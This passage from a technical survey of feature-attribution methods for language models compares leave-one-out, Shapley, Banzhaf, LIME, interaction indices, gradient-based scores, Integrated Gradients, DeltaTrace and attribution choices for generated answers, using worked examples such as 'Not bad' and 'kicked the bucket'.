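| Leave-one-out | 0 | 6 |
| Added alone | 6 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 |
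| Banzhaf value | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first text, only the first word added raises the score, by 6 points. Each word comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 6/3 = 2. The Banzhaf value averages what a word adds to each of the four possible sets of other words. Each word adds 6 points only to the empty set, so its Banzhaf value is 6/4 = 1.5. In the second text, only the last word added raises the score, also by 6 points, and each word gets the same two values as in the first text.

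Leave-one-out would produce a blank heat map for "great, superb, wonderful", although these words together produce the whole score. This is a serious weakness with long prompts, which often repeat information. *TracLLM* (2025), a framework for attribution in long contexts, covers both the situation where one relevant text is enough (the "existence game") and the one where all of them are needed (the "unanimity game"). It proves that a group of texts containing a relevant one always gets a Shapley value above zero, because the group might be added first in the existence game and last in the unanimity game. But neither average shows which of the two situations applies.

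### LIME's regression

LIME takes another route to one score per word. It masks random combinations of words, records the model's score for each, and fits the simplest possible formula to the results: a starting value $\beta_0$ plus a fixed amount $\beta_i$ for each word present. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\left(v(S) - \beta_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i\right)^2$$

where the sum runs over the sampled sets and $w(S)$ is usually larger for versions closer to the original text. The amounts $\beta_i$ are the word scores. LIME generally also favours formulas in which most of these amounts are zero, to keep the explanation short, and ContextCite fits a sparse formula of this kind too.

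Lin and colleagues give no single formula for LIME in their table of summary formulas, because its weights depend on the implementation. For example, with equal weights on all four versions of "Not bad", the regression gives 1.25 to "not" and −0.25 to "bad", the same as the Banzhaf values. If the weight halves with each masked word, "not" gets 1.83 and "bad" gets +0.33, so the sign of "bad" depends on a setting that a heat map does not show.

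One particular weighting makes the regression return Shapley values. For a set of $k$ tokens, it is

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the fitted formula has to match the model's output exactly on both. For "Not bad", the formula must give 0 for the empty text and 1 for the full text, so the two word scores must add up to 1. The model's outputs for the single words are −0.5 and −2. The closest pair of scores that adds up to 1 is 1.25 and −0.25, each 1.75 higher than the model's output for that word.

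### What Shapley's axioms buy

Lloyd Shapley published his formula in 1953 to solve the game theory problem of how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The Shapley value is the only way to divide the profit that meets four conditions, or axioms. Applied to text, they are as follows.

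- Symmetry: two tokens that bring the same gain in every context get the same score. The scores therefore cannot depend on the order in which a program happens to list the tokens.
- Null player: a token that never changes the score gets zero, so no credit leaks to words without any effect.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its word scores are the sums of theirs. One can therefore calculate scores for many replacement words separately and average them, which gives the same result as averaging the model's outputs first.
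- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. This is completeness under another name, and it allows a reader to treat the scores as shares of a total.

Witter and colleagues point out that all probabilistic values, including leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, satisfy the first three axioms. Efficiency is therefore the only axiom that favors Shapley over these alternatives.

A user has to choose between efficiency, which means that the scores add up to the total, and scores that stay consistent when two tokens merge. Suppose a tokenizer treats "the bucket" as one token, so that "kicked the bucket" has two tokens instead of three. Each now gets a Shapley value of 3, although "the" and "bucket" had a combined value of 4 as separate tokens. The Banzhaf value of the merged token is also 3, which is the sum of the two earlier Banzhaf scores of 1.5. The Banzhaf value of a merged token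 always equals the sum of the two separate values, a property called 2-efficiency, but Banzhaf values need not add up to the total.

One can also object that the reasons for a prediction don't have to be divided like a company's profit, where money that goes to one employee cannot go to another. Removing "kicked" from "kicked the bucket" lowers the score by 6 points, while "kicked" by itself adds nothing. Its Shapley value is 2, but adding or removing a word never changes the score by 2 in any context, just as "bad" never changes the score of "Not bad" by −0.25.

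The axioms can be defended without any notion of fairness. We would expect any measurement to give zero to a word that has no effect, and efficiency prevents double counting, such as the 4.5 points that leave-one-out assigns for a rise of 1. Anyone who wants a single number per word must also combine different contexts somehow. Covert and colleagues draw on game theory to argue that the Shapley value has advantages over other ways of dividing credit.

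I find this reply convincing for the first three axioms but only partly for efficiency. Scores that add up to the total are useful for finding how much of it came from each paragraph of a prompt. But they don't show whether deleting a word would change the answer, which leave-one-out measures directly.

The axioms also describe the value function, which is not quite the same as the model, and Chen, Covert and colleagues warn against confusing the two. In the earlier example with two inputs that were always equal, the conditional rule gave a Shapley value of 0.25 to an input that the model ignored. This did not break the null-player axiom, because adding that input changed the value function.

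### The cost of 2ⁿ versions

Leave-one-out requires $n + 1$ runs of the model. Exact Shapley or Banzhaf values can require a run on all $2^n$ versions of the input, which is about a million runs for 20 tokens. Computing them exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method works for every model. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) ran every version only for inputs with up to 25 features, which takes as many as 33.5 million runs. For longer texts, researchers have to estimate the scores from a sample of the versions.

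The most direct way is permutation sampling. A program picks a random order for the tokens, starts with an empty text, adds the tokens one by one and records how much each changes the score. One pass over $n$ tokens takes $n + 1$ model runs and gives one measurement per token. The measurements from each pass add up to the right total, but each token's measurement varies between passes, and its average approaches the true value slowly. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, so halving it takes four times as many.

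"Not bad" is short enough to score exactly, but it shows how large the sampling error can be. In each random order, "bad" contributes either −2 or 1.5. After 100 orders, the estimate has a standard error of 0.175 and about a 7% chance of having the wrong sign. After 400 orders, that chance falls to about 0.2%. Pairing each order with its reverse gives the exact answer here after one pair, and it usually reduces the error for longer texts.

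KernelSHAP samples combinations of tokens and solves the regression that returns Shapley values, so every run of the model helps estimate every token's score. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several estimators on tabular data, using models whose exact Shapley values they could calculate. For inputs with 10 and 79 features, error shrank fastest with KernelSHAP using paired samples. With 280 features, the best methods treated each feature separately and used more runs for those whose effects varied most. The researchers suspected this was because many of the 280 features hardly mattered. To test this, they added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset, and the same kind of method again did best. A long prompt is probably similar, since most of its words have little effect on any one prediction.

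Newer estimators reduce the number of model runs by building an approximation of the model that takes little compute. Witter and colleagues fit decision trees to the sampled outputs, calculate the trees' exact Shapley values, and then correct those values using the remaining differences between the trees and the model. In their experiments on eight datasets, the error was up to 11 times lower than with permutation sampling and up to 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP. However, the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP when there were few samples. Their tests used 10 to 640 runs per feature, which would be 1,000 to 64,000 runs for a 100-token prompt.

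Scoring larger pieces of text is often more practical than scoring single words. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) divides the instructions and other scaffolding around a language model agent into five components. This gives only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so exact Shapley values are easy to compute. But a component's score does not show which words in it mattered. TracLLM therefore searches a long context in layers, and MExGen also moves from larger passages to smaller ones. The scores from two levels need not agree, because Shapley values can depend on where the text is divided, as the merged token in "kicked the bucket" showed.

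*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids random sampling by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up stored passages similar to the current text and checks which tokens followed them. Computing exact Shapley values for individual tokens takes little computation in such a model. The values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour model, and how well they describe the language model depends on how closely the nearest-neighbour model matches it.

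More runs don't help if the score is too coarse. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) applied leave-one-out and LIME to ChatGPT's judgements of film reviews. They used the confidence figures that ChatGPT wrote in its answers, and found them too coarse to measure the effect of single words properly. They add that people would also struggle to say how much one word in a long sentence changes their confidence. Logits, where available, can register much smaller changes.

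### When single scores are not enough

For "Not bad", leave-one-out, Shapley and the effect when added alone disagree because the two words have a joint effect. We can measure this interaction by taking the score with both words, subtracting the score with each word alone and adding back the score with neither:

$$1 - (-0.5) - (-2) + 0 = 3.5$$

So "bad" alone contributes −2, "not" alone contributes −0.5, and the combination contributes another 3.5, for a total of 1. The earlier disagreement comes from how each method treats the 3.5. Scoring each word by its effect when added alone leaves it out. Leave-one-out gives all of it to both words, so its scores add up to 3.5 too much. The Shapley value splits it equally between them.

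The same calculation works for any set of tokens $S$:

$$I_S = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |L|}\, v(L)$$

Qin and colleagues calculated these effects for all the combinations of words in multiple-choice questions. Enouen and Liu (2025) explain in *INSTASHAP* that the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among its members, so the score of token $i$ is the sum of $I_S / |S|$ over all the sets $S$ that contain it. Someone who sees only the final scores cannot tell how much came from the words themselves and how much from their combinations.

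One score per word loses information about how the words interact. The two three-word texts have identical Shapley values, but their interactions have opposite signs. For each pair of words, we can calculate the interaction once with the third word missing and once with it present, then average the two. (This average is the Shapley interaction index, which for three words equals the Banzhaf interaction index.) The average is −3 for "great, superb, wonderful", because the words duplicate each other, and +3 for "kicked the bucket", because the words have their effect only together.

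*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment classifier labels it as positive, and methods with one score per word give positive scores to "never" and "fails". The interaction between the two words shows that the classifier has detected the double negative, but from the separate scores a reader could conclude that it treats "fails" as praise.

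We can measure how much single scores miss by using them to predict the model's score for randomly masked texts. The share of the variation they account for is called $R^2$. For "Not bad", even the best formula without interactions has an $R^2$ of only 0.35. Adding the Shapley values of the words present to the empty text's score of 0 gives an $R^2$ of −0.31, which is worse than predicting the average every time. This is possible because Shapley values fit the full and empty texts exactly, even when that makes them fit the partly masked texts worse.

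The same problem occurs with real models. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that a regression with one score per feature stopped improving as they added more runs, while a method that included interactions kept improving, so the gap between the two was not just sampling error. Enouen and Liu prove a related limit for the conditional rule: Shapley values are enough to reliably decide every hypothesis about a class of models only if none of the models has interactions. As a practical check, they suggest training a model without interactions on the same data. If it is about as accurate as the original, the Shapley values are probably trustworthy. They say the difference in accuracy is very large for language and images.

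Interactions are even harder to estimate than single scores. A prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and Kang and colleagues note that earlier methods could handle only about 20 inputs. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy signal, to choose which words to mask. It then works out the important combinations from how the model's score changes. For 100 inputs, this takes about 20,000 model runs.

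Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 10. They noticed that when several words have an important joint effect, smaller groups of the same words usually do too. In two sets of 20 examples, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word from an important combination were also important. Decision trees are good at finding this kind of pattern, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from them. The evidence for the pattern comes from a small sentiment classifier and a model that matches images with captions, but the method also worked well on question answering with two Llama models of about 8 billion parameters. It still needs many runs, up to 16,384 for a text of 256 words in those experiments.

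ProxySHAP, the method that Thies and colleagues introduced in 2026, also uses trees but calculates their interactions faster and without approximation. It can then correct the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the leading regression method. However, the correction can make the scores less accurate, because its own sampling error grows quickly with the number of tokens in an interaction. For sets of $k$ tokens, the upper bound on the variance is proportional to $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of runs. With $n = 100$ tokens, the bound is 100 times as high for triples as for pairs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. They also tested inputs with over 1,000 features, but exact answers at that size are available only for special kinds of model,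 such as decision trees, and not for a language model with a long prompt.

Interactions can suggest explanations that scores for single words would not. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. Asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values showed that both occurrences of "trolley" pushed it towards the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The interaction fits this idea, but testing it would require changing the wording and running the model again.

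A list of interactions is also harder to read than a heat map, and it can be unstable. When Qin and colleagues changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in a prompt, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only fell from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Most of the important interactions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden instability in the model.

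Part of it may come from the arithmetic, though. A four-word interaction adds and subtracts 16 outputs, so if each output shifts independently by about 0.1, the interaction will typically shift by about 0.4. Kang and colleagues chose a different formula for SPEX, based on the Fourier transform, because the add-and-subtract formula can amplify small variations. Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable, as one would expect if amplification played a part.

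## How do gradient-based scores relate to removal?

Gradient-based methods can score every token with one ordinary run of the model and one backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how sensitive the model's score is to each input number. Leave-one-out needs 101 runs for a 100-token prompt. However, gradient-based methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which companies rarely give to users of their commercial chatbots.

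A gradient is a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. To compare slopes with removal, let $a$ be 1 if "not" is present in the review "Not bad" and 0 if a mask replaces it, and let $b$ do the same for "bad". The formula

$$f(a,b) = -0.5a - 2b + 3.5ab$$

then gives all four logits from the earlier table. It also gives a score for $a = 0.5$, although no review contains half of "not". The slopes are

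$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = -0.5 + 3.5b, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = -2 + 3.5a$$

The partial derivatives of $f$ with respect to $a$ and $b$ are 3 and 1.5 at the full review, where $a = b = 1$. These equal the leave-one-out scores. At the empty review, where $a = b = 0$, they are −0.5 and −2, which equal the effects of adding each word alone. The match is exact because $f$ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its slope equals the change in $f$ as that variable goes from 0 to 1.

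### The baseline inside gradient × input

In a real model, a token's embedding often contains thousands of numbers, each with its own slope, so a method has to combine the slopes into one score. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) use the length of the list of slopes (the square root of the sum of their squares). They prove that this length measures the largest effect a tiny change of a given size in the embedding can have. The score compares the actual token with points right next to it, so nothing is removed. A length also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word supported or opposed the prediction.

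Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the results. If $x_{ij}$ is number $j$ in the embedding of token $i$, the token's score is

$$\sum_j x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

Multiplying the slopes by the input introduces a baseline. A slope times $x_{ij}$ estimates how much the score would fall if $x_{ij}$ became 0, so the sum estimates leave-one-out with a zero embedding as the replacement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that every additive attribution method has a reference point, stated or not, and that many gradient implementations use zeros. To compare with a mask instead, one would multiply each slope by the difference between the token's embedding and the mask's, which could change the scores completely even though the gradient stays the same.

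The estimate is only good if the slope stays roughly constant all the way to the baseline. Consider a model with a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - (1-x)^2$$

Suppose the score is $1-(1-x)^2$ and removing the input changes $x$ from 1 to 0. Removal lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the slope, $2(1-x)$, is 0 at $x = 1$, so gradient × input gives the input an attribution of 0. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about language models and proposes measuring curvature as well, which accounts for the entire change in this example. Gradient × input can also give a nonzero attribution to an input whose removal doesn't change the score. For example, $x(1-x)$ is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but its slope at $x = 1$ is −1.

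Probabilities flatten in the same way. The slope of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 99.9%. Gradient-based scores for a probability can therefore all be tiny when the model gives the token a probability near 100%.

### Adding up the slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients deals with flat regions by measuring the slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for a baseline $x'$ as

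$$IG_{ij} = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

and a token's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the tokens move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual embeddings. In the curved example, the average slope between 0 and 1 is 1, so Integrated Gradients gives the input the full 1 point.

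For "Not bad" with a baseline of zero, both $a$ and $b$ equal $\alpha$ along the path. The scores are

$$\int_0^1 (-0.5 + 3.5\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1.25, \qquad \int_0^1 (-2 + 3.5\alpha)\,d\alpha = -0.25$$

These are the Shapley values.

| Score | Where it measures the slopes | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | At the full review | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | Along the whole path from zero | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

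The agreement also holds for longer texts if the formula multiplies markers of presence in this way. A term that multiplies $k$ markers contributes $1/k$ of its size to each of the $k$ words, because the integral of $\alpha^{k-1}$ from 0 to 1 is $1/k$. Shapley values split interactions equally in the same way.

Real models depend on embeddings less simply than this, so the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. The first input is always the smaller one on the straight path, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. The Shapley value switches each input from its baseline to its actual value all at once. Neither input raises the output until the other has also been switched, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference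 for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

They do have an argument for the straight line. Many paths lead from the baseline to the input, and all of them give scores that add up to the right total. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role in the model and have equal values. (The Shapley value also treats them equally, but it does so by averaging over many paths.)

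The baseline is a separate choice. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zero embeddings, even though these do not correspond to any valid input. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) prefers the mask token where a model has one, because a padding token's embedding could happen to be close to that of a meaningful word. In his experiments on sentiment classifiers, Integrated Gradients did much better in deletion tests with masks than with padding.

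### Halfway between two words

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path between two inputs, such as the embeddings of "bad" and a mask. Most of these gradients come from points between the two, which usually don't match the embedding of any token. The model can process these points, just as it can process a row of zeros, but it was never trained on such inputs. Integrated Gradients therefore has the same problem with out-of-distribution inputs as removal, even though both ends of the path may be ordinary text.

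Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that its points lie closer to real words, though the points are generally still not words themselves. Their method starts from the actual word, picks one of its neighbours in the embedding space, and adjusts the neighbour's numbers where necessary so that each one moves steadily towards the baseline. It then repeats the step from that neighbour. In deletion tests on three models and three sets of reviews, the new path beat the straight one in eight of the nine combinations.

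It is less clear that nearness to words explains the improvement. When Sanyal and Ren picked the neighbour at random from the whole vocabulary, on one model, they still got about 90% of the improvement on one dataset and 65% on another. Enguehard then repeated the comparison with masks instead of padding as the baseline, and the straight path gave a larger drop in log-probability in all nine combinations. He concluded that the lack of words along the path may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

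Enguehard worried more about moving every word at once, because a sentence whose words are all partway between a mask and their actual embeddings may mean something quite different from the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time from a mask to its actual embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. It then divides all the scores by a common factor. The method beat ordinary Integrated Gradients in most of his tests.

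However, Enguehard also shows that the slopes for one word must add up to

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with that word masked})$$

before the division. This is leave-one-out. The path cancels out, and the common factor does not change the ranking of the words. A single extra run per word would give the same scores exactly, whereas the method approximates them with 10 or 50 gradient calculations per word. On 2,000 long film reviews, this took about five days for BERT. Enguehard did not include leave-one-out among his comparison methods, so his results are best read as evidence that leave-one-out does well in deletion tests.

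### Checking the total

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points on the path. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) notes that the gradient method is the special case with a single step and a baseline of zero. More steps bring the scores closer to the exact integral. For "Not bad", the scores should sum to 1. If each step uses the slope at its far end, they sum to 4.5 with one step, 1.35 with ten and 1.035 with a hundred.

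Users can check for errors using completeness, which requires the word scores to add up to the model's score on the input minus its score on the baseline. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, if the model's gradient is continuous, any gap is exactly the numerical error in integrating the gradient along the path. The gap can still be small when individual scores are wrong, because errors in different words' scores may cancel.

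Sundararajan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients usually needed 20 to 300 steps to bring the gap within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Newer language models can also need many steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for a Qwen model. *XU-RS* (2026) compared prompts with 128 references, using 512 points for most of them and 2,048 for five, which took 73,216 gradient calculations in total. Leave-one-out on a 100-token prompt would take far fewer runs, so at these settings Integrated Gradients no longer saves computation over removal.

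Taking more steps also does not help if the score jumps. Suppose the score rises steadily by 1 point along the path but also jumps by 2 points halfway. The total change is 3 points, but the slopes add up to only 1 because the slope is the same just before and just after the jump. The attributions therefore omit the other 2 points, however many steps the program takes. Sundararajan and colleagues state in a footnote that their completeness theorem requires a continuous function.

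Some language models do have such jumps. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. As the embeddings move along the path, the router can suddenly switch a token from one expert to another. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested how much this matters on OLMoE-1B-7B. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each token the model generated in answering 60 questions, with zero embeddings as the baseline. In one condition, the router chose experts afresh at every step along the path. In the other, Nguyen froze the router's choice for the real input, but the weights given to the chosen experts could still change.

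The gap, as a share of the total change in the score, had these medians:

| Steps | Experts chosen afresh | Experts frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With 20 steps and experts chosen afresh, the median was 56%, so it rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. Freezing reduced the gap for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200. Nguyen concludes that switching between experts causes most of the failure, and the comparison is good evidence for this because both conditions used the same model and questions. His program also passed a check on a linear model, where the exact scores are known.

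Jumps alone would not explain the whole gap, though, because a fixed set of jumps should leave a gap that settles as the steps increase, and the median gap did not settle. The frozen version also still had a gap of 17%. Numerical error probably contributed to both results, since other models have needed 500 steps or more. Two other mixture-of-experts models showed a similar pattern in small trials, but freezing did not bring their gaps close to zero either.

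Freezing the choice of experts also changes what the scores describe. The slopes come from a model that cannot switch experts, on a path where the real model would. This improves the sums, but the scores leave out the effect of switching experts, which is part of how the real model responds to the change from baseline to input.

Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, the masked diffusion model from the company where he works. For one version, the gap fell from 27% at 128 steps to 13% at 2,048, with a small rise in between. This fits his explanation, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause. The scores could still be useful when the gap was large. On the mixture-of-experts model, their ranking of tokens beat random rankings in a deletion test for 91% of the generated tokens. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well the ranking did.

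### DeltaTrace and the difference between two runs

Another way to get the total right is to measure the difference between two runs and divide it among the input tokens. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model once on the original prompt and once with all the tokens under study replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. In both runs, the score is the log-probability of the same stored response, taken as a whole. A single backward pass then traces the difference in score to the input tokens.

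DeltaTrace replaces the ordinary gradient, which is the slope of a curve at one point, with the slope of the straight line between the values in the two runs. For $1 - (1-x)^2$, with $x$ at 0 in one run and 1 in the other, that slope is 1, so the input gets the full change of 1 that gradient × input misses. When two changing quantities are multiplied, the method splits their joint effect equally. In "Not bad", each word gets half of the interaction of 3.5, which again produces 1.25 and −0.25. The method applies a rule of this kind to every operation in the model, and the token scores add up to the measured difference without the need to approximate an integral.

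Scores can add up to the correct total and still divide it among the words in different ways. In the earlier example "kicked the bucket", the score is 6 times the product of the three words' markers. If a model multiplies the markers for "kicked" and "the" first and then multiplies the result by the marker for "bucket", DeltaTrace's rule for products gives "kicked" and "the" 1.5 points each and "bucket" 3. If the model starts with "the" and "bucket", "kicked" gets the 3 points instead. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give each word 2 points in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to two older methods because models with identical outputs could get different explanations. This may not matter to someone interested in the model's internal steps, but it makes the scores harder to interpret as effects of removing words.

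Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks with the model Qwen3-8B. It had the best result of seven methods on 10 tasks in a deletion test, and on 11 by a second measure that also depends on the size of the scores. In six tasks that hide sentences known to contain the answer in a long text, it recovered 5.7 to 24.3 percentage points more of this evidence than FlashTrace, a recent method for explaining long responses. In a comparison on 16 examples, the two methods took roughly 11 and 12 seconds in total.

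In the six tasks with hidden sentences, each hidden sentence pairs a label with a value. FlashTrace did better in the deletion test on the three tasks that asked for the values of several labels, while DeltaTrace did better on the three that asked for several values of one label. With eight labels, DeltaTrace recovered only 13.6% of the evidence and FlashTrace only 7.7%. On a set of 48 questions that require combining facts, a third method found all the evidence for one more question than DeltaTrace did. On Qwen3.5-9B, the only other model in the study, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace in the deletion test on 9 of the 13 tasks.

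The deletion test also favours DeltaTrace in one respect. The test replaces words with end-of-sequence tokens, and its last step, with every word replaced, is exactly the masked run that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline. Because DeltaTrace explains the difference from that baseline, it has an advantage in a test that measures the score as the input approaches it. The results on finding known evidence do not depend on the deletion test, so they support the method more strongly. Liang and colleagues list no rule for choosing between experts, and it is not yet known how well the approach works on the kind of model where Integrated Gradients scores failed to add up.

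## What is being explained when the model writes a whole answer?

Most of the examples so far explained one token, such as "liked" or "Recommended". A chatbot's answer can run to hundreds of tokens. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(\text{answer} \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

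The generated prefix consists of the tokens the model has already written when it predicts the next one. Each written token is the output of one factor in this product and an input to all later factors.

"Why did the model write this?" can therefore mean several things. Someone may want to explain the last word or the whole answer. They may want to credit only the prompt, or also the words the model wrote earlier in the answer. If they remove something from the prompt, they also have to decide whether to keep the old answer or let the model write a new one.

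### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone settles these choices. He calls a full set of choices an Attribution Contract. It has five parts, whose initials spell "scope":

- **Score:** the number to divide among the tokens, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed while the method varies everything else.
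- **Output:** the token, phrase or answer to explain.
- **Process:** how the model generates text, for example from left to right or by filling in masks.
- **Eligible features:** the tokens that can receive credit.

In his main example, the prompt is 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."' and the model writes "Le chien est noir." Here are three contracts for it.

| Output | Eligible tokens | What stays fixed | Question |
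|---|---|---|---|
| "noir" | Prompt and prefix | Nothing | Which earlier tokens helped the model predict "noir"? |
| "noir" | Prompt only | "Le chien est" | Given "Le chien est", which prompt tokens led to "noir"? |
| The whole sentence | Prompt only | The French sentence | Which prompt tokens made this translation likely? |

In Nguyen's illustration, the first map assigns most of the credit to "Le chien est", which helps to predict what kind of word comes next. The second assigns it to "black". Both can be correct because they are answers to different questions.

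The model reads the fixed prefix "Le chien est" in every run, but the method never moves these words towards the baseline, so they get a score of exactly zero even though they contribute to the prediction. The scores of the prompt tokens then add up to the prompt's effect given those three words, and leave out its effect on the choice of those words. For instance, "dog" led the model to write "chien", a masculine noun that requires "noir" rather than "noire". With "chien" already in place, removing "dog" may hardly affect "noir".

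Models that fill in masks have no fixed next token, so the process part of the contract raises further questions. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", one can ask which prompt words explain "Paris" and at which stage of filling in the masks the model settled on it.

### Credit for the model's own words

Nguyen measured how much these choices matter on OLMoE-1B-7B, the mixture-of-experts model whose Integrated Gradients scores failed to add up. The model answered the first 120 questions from the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in up to 16 tokens each. He then applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each token it wrote, so that both the prompt and the prefix could receive attribution.

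The generated prefix received 29% of the attribution, measured by the absolute values of the scores. The question received 25%, the system prompt (general instructions that come before the question) received 10%, and the formatting tokens of the chat template received the other 36%. Much of that 36% went to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which tends to attract a model's attention although it carries no content.

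A reader who sees more credit on the answer than on the question might conclude that the question did not matter much. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The earlier words of the answer may have received their credit for passing on information that came from the question.

He gives the example of a model that invents a fact while summarising a document. The attribution map for the invented word highlights the preceding words of the summary and gives little weight to the document. The document may still have contributed to the mistake. A second map, which keeps the preceding words fixed and removes only words from the document, might highlight a passage that the model misread. Someone who saw only the first map might rule out the document and try to fix the way the model generates text instead.

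The second map can also mislead, because if only the document can receive credit, it receives 100% of the credit even when it had almost no effect. Checking whether the document mattered requires looking at the size of the scores as well as their shares.

Holding the prefix fixed also changed which prompt tokens ranked highest. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On average, 56% of the top five tokens were the same. One reason for such a change is that the prompt and the prefix interact. When both are eligible for attribution, Integrated Gradients divides their joint effects between them, but when the prefix is fixed, it assigns those effects entirely to the prompt tokens.

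Nguyen then went back to the first contract and changed only the score:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Shared among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The last row may seem odd, because a token's log-probability always rises when its probability does. Leave-one-out would rank the words identically with either score, since the removal that lowers the probability most also lowers its logarithm most. Integrated Gradients can rank them differently because it adds up slopes along a path, and at each point the slope of the probability is the slope of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. Points where the token is improbable therefore count for little in the probability score but fully in the log-probability score. The logit differs because it ignores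 the logits of the competing tokens.

These figures come from one attribution method, one model, and short answers to 120 of the 3,610 questions in the set. In a long answer the prefix eventually contains far more tokens than the question, so its share could well be larger. Numerical error may also explain part of the reordering. The Integrated Gradients scores for this model added up to values far from the totals they should match, and two rough approximations can produce different rankings even when the exact scores would agree. Repeating each ranking with more steps along the path would help show how much of the reordering is due to numerical error.

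### Removing sentences from the context

Many users want to know which part of a document led to an answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, treat this as a regression problem. Their method, also called ContextCite, works as follows:

1. Make shortened versions of the context by keeping or deleting each sentence at random, with equal chances.
2. For each version, compute the probability $p$ that the model would give to its original answer.
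3. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds of the answer from the sentences present:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

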